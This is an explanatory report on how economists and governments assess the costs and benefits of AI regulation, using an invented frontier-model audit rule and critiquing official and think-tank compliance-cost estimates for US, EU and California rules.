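# Economic and regulatory analysis for AI policy research

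## What economic analysis asks of an AI proposal

Economic analysis of regulation is the study of what a rule would change, for whom, and at what cost. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's expected gains and losses to everyone it affects, in money where possible, compared with what would happen without it. A regulatory impact assessment is the official document in which a government compares a proposed rule with its alternatives before adopting it. Both are used for regulation in general, and there are many AI proposals to assess. State legislators in the United States introduced more than 600 AI-related bills in 2024, and fewer than 100 became law, according to figures cited in a paper on the costs of state and local AI rules by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation.

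An economist puts roughly the same questions to any such bill, and the order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. What market failure does the rule address?
2. What is the baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule?
3. What are the alternatives?
4. What does the rule cost?
5. How will firms respond to it?
6. Who pays in the end?
7. Is the last unit of stringency worth its price?

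Official guidance covers similar ground. A primer on American practice from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, puts evidence of a "significant, systemic market failure or other problem" first and the baseline second. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) also have seven questions, beginning with whether the problem exists and would persist without action. Two of the seven are not in the list above: why the EU should act instead of its member states, and how officials will check afterwards whether the rule worked. The guidelines include firms' responses in a broad question about impacts and "unintended consequences" instead of treating them separately. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) report in *By Invitation Only* that the Commission was revising the whole framework in October 2026, so the 2021 text may soon be replaced.

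### An invented audit rule

This section illustrates the questions with an invented example, which uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

A law requires an independent safety audit before each major release of an AI model. It covers six frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), each of which makes two major releases a year. An audit costs $10 million and delays the release by one month. The law therefore leads to twelve audits and twelve delayed releases a year.

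### What the market gets wrong

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, left alone, produce a bad result even though each of them acts sensibly. The one usually cited in AI safety is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller do not take it into account. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital, the harm falls on patients, who neither sold the chatbot nor bought it.

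The effect on a developer's choices is simple to write down. Let *x* be the developer's spending on safety tests and *p(x)* the probability of a serious incident, which falls as *x* rises. An incident costs the developer *D* in lawsuits and lost customers, and costs everyone else *E*. The developer picks *x* to minimize

*x + p(x)·D*,

while the total cost to society is

*x + p(x)·(D + E)*.

Suppose another $1 million of testing would cut the probability of an incident by one in a thousand, and that an incident would cost the developer $200 million and outsiders $2 billion. The testing would save the developer $200,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't pay for it. It would save society as a whole $2.2 million on average. The developer is neither reckless nor badly informed about the risk, but it weighs only the costs it bears itself. A rule can be worth having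 because most of the costs fall on others.

Externalities can also be positive. The Cato paper stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose benefits spill over to firms and industries that never dealt with the inventor. If so, the developer's lost revenue understates the total loss from a month's delay, just as its legal bills understate the total harm from an accident. An analysis needs to count both kinds of spillover, because omitting either one biases the result.

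Markets can also fail because customers may be unable to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which leaves developers little reason to pay for safety. Publishing test results might be enough to fix that problem. Publication alone will do much less about an externality, because well-informed buyers may go on buying a model that harms other people.

### The engineer's question and the economist's

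An engineer who hears about the audit rule will probably ask whether the audit would catch the flaw. That is a good question, but economists can't answer it. They ask what changes because the law requires the audit. The two questions can have very different answers, mostly because of the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule.

Suppose that one major release in ten has a serious flaw and that an audit finds 60% of the flaws it looks for. These numbers are invented for this comparison only. With twelve releases a year, there would be an average of 1.2 flawed models, and the engineer's estimate is that audits would find 0.72 of them, or roughly three every four years.

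Suppose that four of the six developers would have bought an equivalent audit anyway because large customers insist on it. The law then changes nothing for their eight releases a year. The other two developers make four releases a year, of which 0.4 on average are flawed, and their own staff would have caught half of those flaws before release. An audit that finds 60% of the remaining 0.2 catches 0.12 flawed models a year, or about one every eight years. This is one-sixth of the previous paragraph's figure, even though the audit is just as effective. The estimate is still generous, because the flaws that a company's own testers miss are likely to be harder to find.

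The correction applies to the costs too. The law adds no expense for developers who would have paid for an audit anyway, so an analyst should exclude their eight audits from both the costs and the benefits.

The engineer's estimate can also be too low. Developers who know that an outsider will inspect the model may test harder beforehand, so the auditors find very little even though the law has worked well. Judged by the number of flaws caught, such a law would look like a failure. But the rule as described doesn't require anyone to repair what an auditor finds. Whether an unfavorable audit stops a release depends on what regulators, insurers and customers do with the result, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

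A baseline can also change over time. The European Commission tells its officials to measure against a "dynamic baseline", one that accounts for other policies and expected events. This is hard to do for AI, because testing methods improve and other jurisdictions pass their own laws. A rule that would add a great deal this year might add little in three years. It could also add more if competition led developers to cut back on tests they now run voluntarily.

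The analysis also evaluates alternatives in the same way, against the same baseline, because a proposal that is better than doing nothing can still be worse than a cheaper version of it. Lawmakers could require audits only of models above some capability threshold, or make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. They could also require audits of a random third of releases. That would take four audits a year instead of twelve, and it might keep much of the deterrent, since developers would not know in advance which releases the auditors would pick.

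### Counting the costs

The first cost to count is compliance cost, which is what a regulated body spends on staff, outside services and equipment to obey a rule. In the example, audit fees alone come to $120 million a year if every audit is additional. The second is delay cost, the value that users and developers lose because a product arrives later. The older model stays on sale during the extra month, so users lose only a month of the new model's improvements.

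Both rest on opportunity cost, the value of the best thing that a person or firm gives up by choosing something else. When a company assigns its best security engineers to prepare for an audit, the opportunity cost is whatever they would have built or fixed in those weeks. The Cato paper divides the opportunity cost of AI rules into a short-run part, which is the expense of administering the rule plus the output that firms forgo, and a long-run part, which is the products that are never created. The long-run part may well be larger, and it is very hard to measure because nobody can survey the users of a product that does not exist. That difficulty doesn't justify assuming it is zero or choosing whatever figure suits the argument. Inaction also has an opportunity cost, because without the audit society gives up whatever protection from harm it would have provided.

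How a cost varies with the size of the business also matters. A fixed cost, such as training a model, stays the same however much a firm sells, while a variable cost, such as the computing power used to answer users' queries, rises with output. The audit fee is fixed for each release, so it is 0.1% of revenue for a model that earns $10 billion but 20% for one that earns $50 million. This is why people often assume that regulation burdens the smallest firms most.

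The evidence from the American economy as a whole is more mixed. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* uses detailed data on occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. The share rises with firm size and then falls, and at firms with around 500 employees it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms. Exemptions for very small firms are one plausible reason. The measure covers only wages, so it would largely miss fees paid to outside auditors, and 500 employees is small for a frontier developer. Still, the finding suggests that an analysis can't infer how the burden falls across firms from the fixed cost alone, and must also consider which firms the rule exempts.

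Costs and benefits also arrive at different times. The Commission's guidelines observe that costs often come early and benefits only later, and economists handle this by discounting, which means counting later costs and benefits for less than present ones at a stated yearly rate. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

*B / (1 + r)^t*.

If an audit today prevents $1 billion of damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack 20 years from now, the present value of that benefit is about $673 million at a 2% discount rate, $554 million at 3%, and $258 million at 7%.

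American officials have fought over those three rates. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the older pair, 7% for investment and 3% for consumption, with a single 2% rate, as the environmental group EDGI recounts in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. EDGI supports the change because a lower rate favors policies that protect future generations. In January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the White House budget office to revoke the 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version. The office rescinded the 2023 guidance that February, as Susan Dudley notes in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025).

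The choice of discount rate matters less for AI policy if one expects the worst harms soon. A $1 billion harm five years away has a present value of $906 million at a 2% discount rate and $713 million at 7%. That gap is modest compared with the uncertainty about whether the harm will happen at all.

### How firms respond, and who pays

The example so far assumes that the six developers obey the rule and change nothing else. Real companies adjust, and economists measure the adjustment with elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another that causes it. If an AI company raises its price by 10% and its customers use 20% less, the elasticity of demand is −2.

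The same idea applies to the number of releases. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, a $10 million audit raises the cost of release by 1%, which would change developers' plans only if the elasticity were unusually high. For a developer whose rival is about to launch, the month's delay may matter more. The rule also covers only *major* releases, so a developer could reach the same model through a series of small updates and avoid the audit. An elasticity estimated from past data would not predict this, because the definition that makes it worthwhile did not exist when the data were collected.

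Two branches of economics study such responses. Industrial organization studies how firms compete, especially when there are few of them. It covers how they set prices and quality, when new firms can enter, and what happens when firms merge. It matters in a market with six frontier developers because a cost that is minor for those six might keep out a seventh. Trade economics studies why goods, services and production cross borders, and how tariffs, export bans and differences in national rules affect prices and incomes on each side. It matters for the audit rule once a developer can release a model from a country that has no such rule.

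These responses also determine incidence, which is who ultimately bears a cost. The developer pays the auditor, but customers may bear part of the fee through higher prices. A proposal can produce a net benefit and still cause heavy losses for some people. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials should assess effects on society as a whole and on particular groups.

### The last unit of stringency

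Lawmakers usually have to decide how much a rule should require as well as whether to adopt it. They can make an audit longer or shorter, for example, so the final question is how much auditing to require. Marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, helps answer it. For a company that runs a chatbot, the marginal cost of an answer is the cost of the electricity and chip time it uses. For an audit, the unit might be one more percentage point of serious flaws found. The rule and the schedule below are hypothetical.

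| Cost of one audit | Serious flaws found | Extra cost over the row above | Extra flaws found | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 30% | $2 million | 30 points | $0.07 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $3 million | 20 points | $0.15 million |
| $10 million | 60% | $5 million | 10 points | $0.5 million |
| $20 million | 64% | $10 million | 4 points | $2.5 million |

Suppose that each point is worth $1 million to society. The $20 million audit then brings benefits of $64 million, more than three times its cost, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But the second $10 million adds only $4 million of benefit. The $10 million audit is therefore better for society, with a net gain of $50 million compared with $44 million for the $20 million audit. Both figures are per audit and leave out the delay.

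The same reasoning shows why stopping too early is a mistake. The $2 million audit has by far the best ratio of benefits to costs, fifteen to one, but it is the wrong choice because spending another $3 million would add $20 million in benefits. A limit on costs alone cannot reveal that mistake. The 2025 executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains such a limit. With some exceptions, it required the total incremental cost of the new regulations that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025 to be "significantly less than zero", after counting the savings from repeals. An agency can meet that target by repealing a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs.

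## How governments assess the impact of rules, and which AI laws go unassessed

Nearly every American requirement to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, including the 2025 order, applies to federal agencies. Legislatures can usually pass laws without this analysis. This is a large exception for AI, because legislatures created the main duties on frontier developers in both California and the European Union.

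### From an agency's draft to the courts

A federal agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power, so the process begins with a statute. A rule with large economic effects then goes through five stages:

1. The agency drafts the rule and writes a cost-benefit analysis, following a guidance document called Circular A-4.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews both. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.
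3. The agency publishes the proposed rule and takes comments from the public.
4. The agency revises the rule, and OIRA reviews the final version before publication.
5. Opponents can ask a court, or Congress, to strike the rule down.

OIRA has 90 days to review a rule and can take another 30, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. It checks the agency's analysis and whether the rule fits the president's priorities, and it most often approves rules with changes. Graham and Noe (2026), who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, put its staff at 40 to 60 people in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* and argue that its benefits far exceed its budget. In their example, which assumes that OIRA improves a single $1 billion rule by 10%, the $100 million gain is ten times the office's annual budget.

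Public comments can lead agencies to change rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 51 rules and found that agencies had changed the text of 31, most often in response to comments.

In court, challengers usually argue that the agency exceeded its powers under the statute or that its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that it failed to give adequate reasons. That standard lets a judge examine the cost-benefit analysis. The agency has to explain why it chose a particular discount rate or model, but it doesn't have to persuade the judge that the choice was the best one.

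### Whether the analysis could sink a frontier AI rule

In the first half of 2024, one researcher asked whether these requirements might stop a federal rule on frontier AI. The worry was that official methods would count slower innovation as a cost and give little weight to risks that nobody can measure. The researcher read the literature, interviewed a few lawyers, one of whom had advised OIRA, and concluded that cost-benefit analysis was unlikely to stop such a rule. The researcher acknowledged that most of the individual judgments rested on two to four sources.

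Agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they send to OIRA, and about 30% of the rules that opponents challenge in court fail there. If every major rule that wasn't withdrawn were challenged in court, those rates would imply that roughly 34% of rules fail at one stage or the other (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.30). That figure covers failure for any reason. Agencies also withdraw rules for political reasons, and sometimes resubmit them, while most lawsuits turn on procedure or the wording of the statute. Failure rates also vary widely between administrations. By one count, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its regulatory cases as of July 2019.

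The better reason for the conclusion is that most analyses are too thin to influence much. Cecot and Hahn, two scholars of regulation, examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put numbers on at least some of the costs and some of the benefits for only 37. Agency staff often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. OIRA can't learn from a few pages of qualitative discussion that a rule is 20% too strict, so it has little basis for demanding changes. The researcher guessed that fewer than 15% of rules reach OIRA with an analysis good enough to shape them. Even when the analysis is good, a White House that badly wants a rule will usually get it over the objections of OIRA's staff.

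Narrow technical rules are the exception, since OIRA commonly tightens or loosens them based on quantitative analysis. In AI policy, a rule that fixes the number of hours of testing therefore gives OIRA's economists far more to analyze than a general duty to manage risk.

Courts have been lenient when a rule's benefits are hard to measure. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had not quantified that benefit. The court wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, has argued that a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive on similar grounds. The same reasoning could support a rule against AI catastrophes, though a judge might accept it more readily for financial crises, which have happened many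 times.

None of this covers what happens before a draft reaches OIRA. An agency that expects objections may weaken a rule or drop it, and the 6% doesn't include rules dropped at that stage.

### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) reports early results in which the government won about 50% of disputes over what a statute means, compared with about 70% before the decision. An AI safety rule would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge if the agency had to base it on an older statute that never mentions AI.

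Graham and Noe go further, arguing that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis close to compulsory. Many statutes allow an agency to regulate as it finds "appropriate" or "reasonable". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. *Loper Bright* cites that case in discussing how judges should read such flexible words. So an agency that ignores costs may now be exceeding its legal powers as well as giving poor reasons. Graham and Noe point to a 2023 ruling against a rule requiring GPS trackers on fishing boats, in which the judges found the benefits insignificant compared with the financial and privacy costs. In 2026 a court threw out a rule on merger notifications, partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs.

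It is unclear how widely this applies. Nearly all the recent lower-court rulings that Graham and Noe cite come from the Fifth Circuit, which covers the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But opponents of a national rule can often choose to sue there, so strict courts in that one region may be enough to constrain national rules. The 2024 conclusion that judges would rarely examine the economics closely is now weaker.

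Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, governs OIRA review and requires a full analysis of rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked the change on his first day back in office, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated July 19, uses the $100 million figure. The invented audit rule from the previous section would add $120 million a year in audit fees if every audit is additional, so on fees alone it would need a full analysis today but would not have needed one under Biden's order. If four of the six developers would have bought audits anyway, the additional fees are $40 million, and whether the rule needs a full analysis depends on the cost of delay.

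Biden's officials defended the higher threshold as a way to save analysts' time for the rules that matter. Graham and Noe reply, fairly, that nobody checked whether analyzing rules between $100 million and $200 million costs more than it is worth.

Circular A-4, which sets the discount rates discussed earlier, was also changed and then changed back. The 2023 version did not apply to new proposals until March 1, 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB revoked it less than a year later, on February 12, 2025, according to *Trump Regulatory Policy*, Notice & Comment's list of that year's orders and memos.

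The return to the older rates of 3% and 7% matters most for harms far in the future. The 2023 circular's 2% rate applied only through 2079 and then fell gradually to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Damage of $1 billion a century from now has a present value of $138 million at a constant 2%, $52 million at 3%, and just over $1 million at 7%. The 2003 text does let agencies show results at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The 2023 version also called for more attention to who gains and who loses, and it included the worldwide effects of climate change. Shapiro judges in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that its changes generally made the analysis more favorable to regulation. Supporters of AI safety rules therefore lost a method that would probably have made the formal analysis of those rules more favorable.

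Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, is the first to require independent agencies to send their draft rules to OIRA for review. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers the FTC, one of the federal agencies more likely to write an AI rule.

The January 2025 deregulation order that contains the cost limit also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The order exempts rules that concern military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions. Export controls on AI chips would plausibly be exempt. A testing requirement from a civilian agency probably would not be, unless the budget director waived the limit or the White House asked for an exemption.

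It is unclear how much the ten-for-one requirement constrains agencies. During Trump's first term the ratio was two for one, and officials later told the Government Accountability Office that eight of the nine major deregulatory actions it had selected would likely have happened anyway. In his second term, OIRA reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation over eight months. Government Executive (2026) reports that the George Washington University center found OIRA had "gamed its methodology" to reach that ratio. In *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), the center also asks how much of the claimed saving comes from real deregulation and how much from housekeeping.

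The claims have since grown. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, describes a plan published in July that targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings, a figure that counts only costs, not benefits. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the regulations they roll back. Official accounts can't currently settle the matter, because the last federal report on the benefits and costs of regulation was an incomplete draft for fiscal year 2023, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*. The institute favors deregulation, so it has no obvious motive to complain about this.

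Repealing a rule now takes less analysis than writing one. An October 2025 memo from OIRA's acting head cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 if the agency considers the old rule "facially unlawful". According to Notice & Comment, the memo suggests that a cost-benefit analysis might not be worthwhile when repealing these allegedly unlawful rules, and seems to leave the choice to the agency.

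Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution, and the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law. Graham and Noe count 42 cancellations up to February 4, 2026, of which Trump signed 38. Cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in the process, so Congress can cancel a rule whose benefits exceed its costs. Congress also can't use the Act to amend a rule, so it has to cancel the whole rule or leave it in place. An AI rule that an agency finished late in a presidency would be at risk of cancellation if the other party then won both the White House and Congress.

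A frontier AI rule would face a harder path in late 2026 than the researcher described in 2024, mostly because of a cap on costs, less deferential judges, and a White House opposed to new rules. Better economic analysis accounts for little of the added difficulty. The next president could undo the White House's part by signing an order.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and California

The European Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, so in Europe the analysis covers legislation as well as agency rules. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that includes outside experts, then reads the draft assessment and gives an opinion. If the opinion is negative, the Commission normally has to revise the draft.

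The board met on the draft assessment for the EU AI Act in December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. Officials revised it substantially, the board gave a positive opinion in March 2021, and the Commission published its proposal in April. The assessment compared a voluntary labeling scheme, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk systems only, and binding requirements for all AI systems. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Many American analyses lack a real comparison of alternatives like this one.

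Britain assessed its options for regulating AI before it had a bill. Alongside a 2023 policy paper, the government compared doing nothing with three alternatives: existing regulators following voluntary principles, existing regulators with a legal duty to have regard to those principles, and a new central AI regulator with binding requirements. The consultancy Frontier Economics supplied evidence on costs. Such an early comparison can still change the policy, since ministers have not yet committed themselves to a text, but estimates of what companies would pay to comply are imprecise because the requirements have not been drafted. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, checks the quality of British impact assessments in general.

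California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment when a state agency proposes a rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The agency must estimate effects on jobs, businesses and investment and compare alternatives. The state's Department of Finance comments on the assessment but can't block the rule, so it has less power than OIRA. The California privacy agency did an assessment for its rules on automated decision-making, and the next section covers its cost estimates.

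### Laws that skip the procedure

California's requirement applies to agencies, so it did not cover the state's best-known AI safety law, SB 53, which the legislature passed. SB 53 was the narrower successor to a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analyzed the bill's fiscal effects, meaning its effects on the government's own budget. The bill's July 2025 version required large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, with penalties of up to $10 million. The final law left out the audit requirement.

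The committee's analysis of the cost covers these items:

| Who bears the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants |
| Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster |
| University of California | Unknown, if it ends up running the cluster |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown, for whistleblower cases |
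| Courts | Unknown, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour |

Every line in the table is a cost to the state. The analysis doesn't estimate what developers would spend, what delayed releases would cost, or how much harm the law might prevent. This scope is appropriate for the committee, whose job is to protect the state budget, but the omitted costs could easily be larger than the ones listed. If the yearly audit cost each developer a hypothetical $1 million, well below the $10 million in the earlier example, three developers would together pay more than the Department of Justice expected to spend in a normal year.

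The same version of the bill allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. If the change had a big enough economic impact, the attorney general would have to produce a full assessment, though the legislature created all the underlying duties without one.

When a congressional committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates its effect on the federal budget. Under a 1995 law, the office also says whether the bill's mandates would cost private companies more than a set amount. It doesn't estimate the bill's benefits. But Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2025. Federal AI policy that year came mostly through executive orders, guidance and interim rules, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes. A president can sign an executive order without a cost-benefit analysis.

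The EU's duties on general-purpose models went unassessed for a different reason. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include them, so its impact assessment could not have covered them. Governments in the Council of the EU began to add provisions on general-purpose AI later that year. The European Parliament wrote its own version in 2023, after ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and negotiators settled the text that December. Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

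Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". Neither appears to have published an assessment of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and are probably the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers. The official cost figures for the Act are based on the 2021 proposal, which had a different set of obligations, so they don't measure the cost of these duties.

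## Estimating what a rule costs to comply with

Official estimates of what a rule will cost firms mostly come from multiplying hours of work by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. Anyone can check the multiplication, so the disputes are about the inputs. For AI laws, rival estimates of the same rule have differed by a factor of ten. Some of that gap reflects real uncertainty, but a surprising amount comes from mistakes.

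### The standard cost model

Economists call this multiplication the standard cost model. The version in the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025), a companion to the guidelines described earlier, prices each task that a law creates and multiplies the price by how often firms have to do it:

*yearly cost = (hours × hourly rate) × (number of firms × times per year)*

The hourly rate is gross pay plus overheads such as premises and IT equipment. Officials set overheads at 25% of pay unless they have better data. They add up the cost of all the tasks, including easily forgotten ones such as reading the rule, training staff and meeting with lawyers and auditors, then subtract the cost of any old duties that the law abolishes.

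Firms do some of this work only once. An estimate therefore needs a first-year cost, *F*, and a recurring cost, *R*, for each later year. At a discount rate *r*, the present value of ten years of compliance is

*F + R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)⁹*.

The model counts only what the rule adds to the baseline. In the Commission's example, a company has to report several greenhouse gases under EU law but would have had to report carbon dioxide under national law anyway. If the carbon dioxide report makes up 60% of the work, the EU rule adds the other 40%.

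The standard cost model was built to measure the cost of paperwork. The Commission distinguishes administrative costs, such as keeping a register of pollutant emissions, from adjustment costs, such as installing filters to reduce them. It does not treat the cost of testing a product for a certificate as administrative. An analyst who applied the model strictly to an AI safety law would therefore count the hours spent writing up a test but not the test itself, which could easily cost more. The analyst would have to add adjustment costs separately, using similar arithmetic.

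To simplify the work, officials assume that every firm obeys the rule, and they base the hours spent on compliance on a "normally efficient" firm. They also tend to ignore changes in behavior. The UK government, for example, leaves any "cooling effect" of regulation out of its estimates of administrative burden.

### California's risk assessments

The California privacy agency's rules are a good test of the model, because the economists who estimated their cost showed most of their work. The rules require some businesses to write a risk assessment before they use personal data in certain ways, and to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the August 2024 draft. The agency revised that draft before the new obligations began, which FPF (2025), a privacy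 think tank, dates to January 2026.

For the risk assessments, the calculation has four steps:

1. People in the industry suggested that the rule would add 120 hours of work per firm.
2. Clerical staff earn $25.91 an hour, compliance officers $42.67 and lawyers $100.61. The economists couldn't tell how the three groups would divide the work, so they took a simple average, $56.40.
3. The cost per firm is 120 × $56.40 = $6,768.
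4. California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses in the state. If all of them had to write a risk assessment, the total would be $354 million.

The first step matters most. Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that a complete risk assessment typically takes months and involves several employees. But they reason that existing laws against unfair business practices already require companies to know what data they use, why they use it and whom it might harm, so the new rule only requires them to organize and record what they know.

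That is the correct method, but it assumes that firms obey existing laws. If a full assessment takes 500 hours and half the firms have never done any of this work (both numbers are invented), the average rises to 310 hours and the total cost to $915 million. Whether to attribute the extra spending to the new rule is a matter of convention, but firms bear it either way.

The economists took other shortcuts. They made no deduction for firms that already do much of what California's rule calls for because they follow Europe's data protection law or Colorado's privacy law, which makes the estimate too high. They also counted one assessment per firm, although some firms will need several, which makes it too low. The estimate also depends on the average wage used. The cost per firm would be $12,073 if lawyers did all the work and $3,109 if clerks did.

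Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 businesses used personal data in ways that trigger the rules, so the economists calculated the cost for three levels of coverage and averaged the results. They did the same for the rules on automated decisions, assuming that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days. That is 240 to 360 hours, and the table uses the midpoint of 300.

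| Share of businesses affected | Number of businesses | Risk assessments, first year | Automated decisions, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,431 million |
| Average of the three | | $207 million | $835 million |

Averaging the three scenarios is equivalent to assuming that 58% of businesses are affected, a share that nobody has defended. With scenarios of 25%, 50% and 75%, the average for risk assessments would have been $177 million instead of $207 million. The $207 million figure is a reasonable placeholder, but the range from $89 million to $354 million is more informative.

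The economists assumed that costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of the first year's. That gives $31 million to $62 million a year for risk assessments and $125 million to $250 million a year for automated decisions. They offered little evidence for those percentages, though any long-run total depends heavily on them.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimates that the whole package of regulations costs $3.5 billion in the first year. Cybersecurity audits account for $2.0 billion of that and the rules on automated decisions for less than a quarter, so quoting the total as the cost of regulating AI would overstate it.

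### What business critics objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a review of these figures. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) argue that the official estimates put costs much too low and benefits much too high. The Chamber had an interest in that conclusion, but several of the criticisms are sound.

The wages leave out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which add 30% or more to what an employer pays. The Commission's default of adding 25% for overheads also suggests that wages alone understate the cost. Adding 30% raises the cost of a risk assessment from $6,768 to about $8,800, and Genest and Williams calculate that it would add more than $1 billion to the cost of the package.

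They also object that the economists left out tens of thousands of companies in other states that sell to Californians. That choice is defensible for an agency that has to report effects on California businesses, but not for an analysis of costs to everyone affected.

The most important omission is the cost of the staff who would have to make decisions by hand, year after year, for people who opt out of automated ones. For the opt-out, the economists priced only the programming. If many people opted out, the staff would probably cost more than the programming.

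Genest and Williams found an error in the forecast of cybercrime losses used to estimate the rules' benefits. Reported losses from corporate data breaches had grown by 529%, or roughly 6.3-fold, over seven years. The forecasters divided 529% by eight to get 66% a year, and then compounded it. Growth of 66% a year for seven years would produce a 35-fold increase. The correct rate is 30%. Correcting this and the other growth rates reduces the forecast of California businesses' losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion, which also reduces the savings that the agency credited to its rules.

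They also noticed that the economists had used the baseline inconsistently. The economists assumed that existing law already required most of the risk assessment work when they estimated costs, but credited the new rules with a large drop in cybercrime when they estimated benefits. The rule causes both the costs and the benefits of that work if firms don't already do it, and neither if they do.

### Ten-year totals that are ten times too high

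In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, uses the California figures to explore what AI laws might cost nationwide. He dislikes averaging scenarios and prefers to assume that every covered business will have to comply. He also tries market rates for outside contractors. At $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant, a 120-hour risk assessment costs $17,760.

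Full coverage is a sensible upper bound but a poor best guess, because the rules apply only to certain uses of data. The contractor rates are more plausible for small firms with no compliance staff. Even for those firms, a consultant who writes risk assessments every week might need fewer than 120 hours.

Rinehart then added up ten years of costs at a 2% discount rate, which the official assessment hadn't done. Using the official averages, he reports $4.4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and about $18 billion to $28.3 billion for automated decisions. These totals can't be right. The official cost of the rules on automated decisions is $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to at most $3.1 billion before discounting. Discounting can only reduce that sum.

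His printed totals match what you get by adding up all ten years of costs and multiplying the sum by 9.16, the present value, at 2%, of receiving $1 at the start of each of ten years. That would be a mistake, because it treats the entire ten-year cost as though firms paid it again every year. The same calculation reproduces his other published totals, including those that use hours estimated by language models.

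The corrected column below counts the first year in full and discounts the nine that follow.

| Ten-year cost at 2% | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| Automated decisions, official average | $18–28.3 billion | $1.86–2.88 billion |
| Risk assessments, every business | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.22 billion |
| Automated decisions, every business | $31–49 billion | $3.2–4.9 billion |
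| Risk assessments, every business, hours from Claude and Grok | $47.3–74.1 billion | $4.8–7.5 billion |

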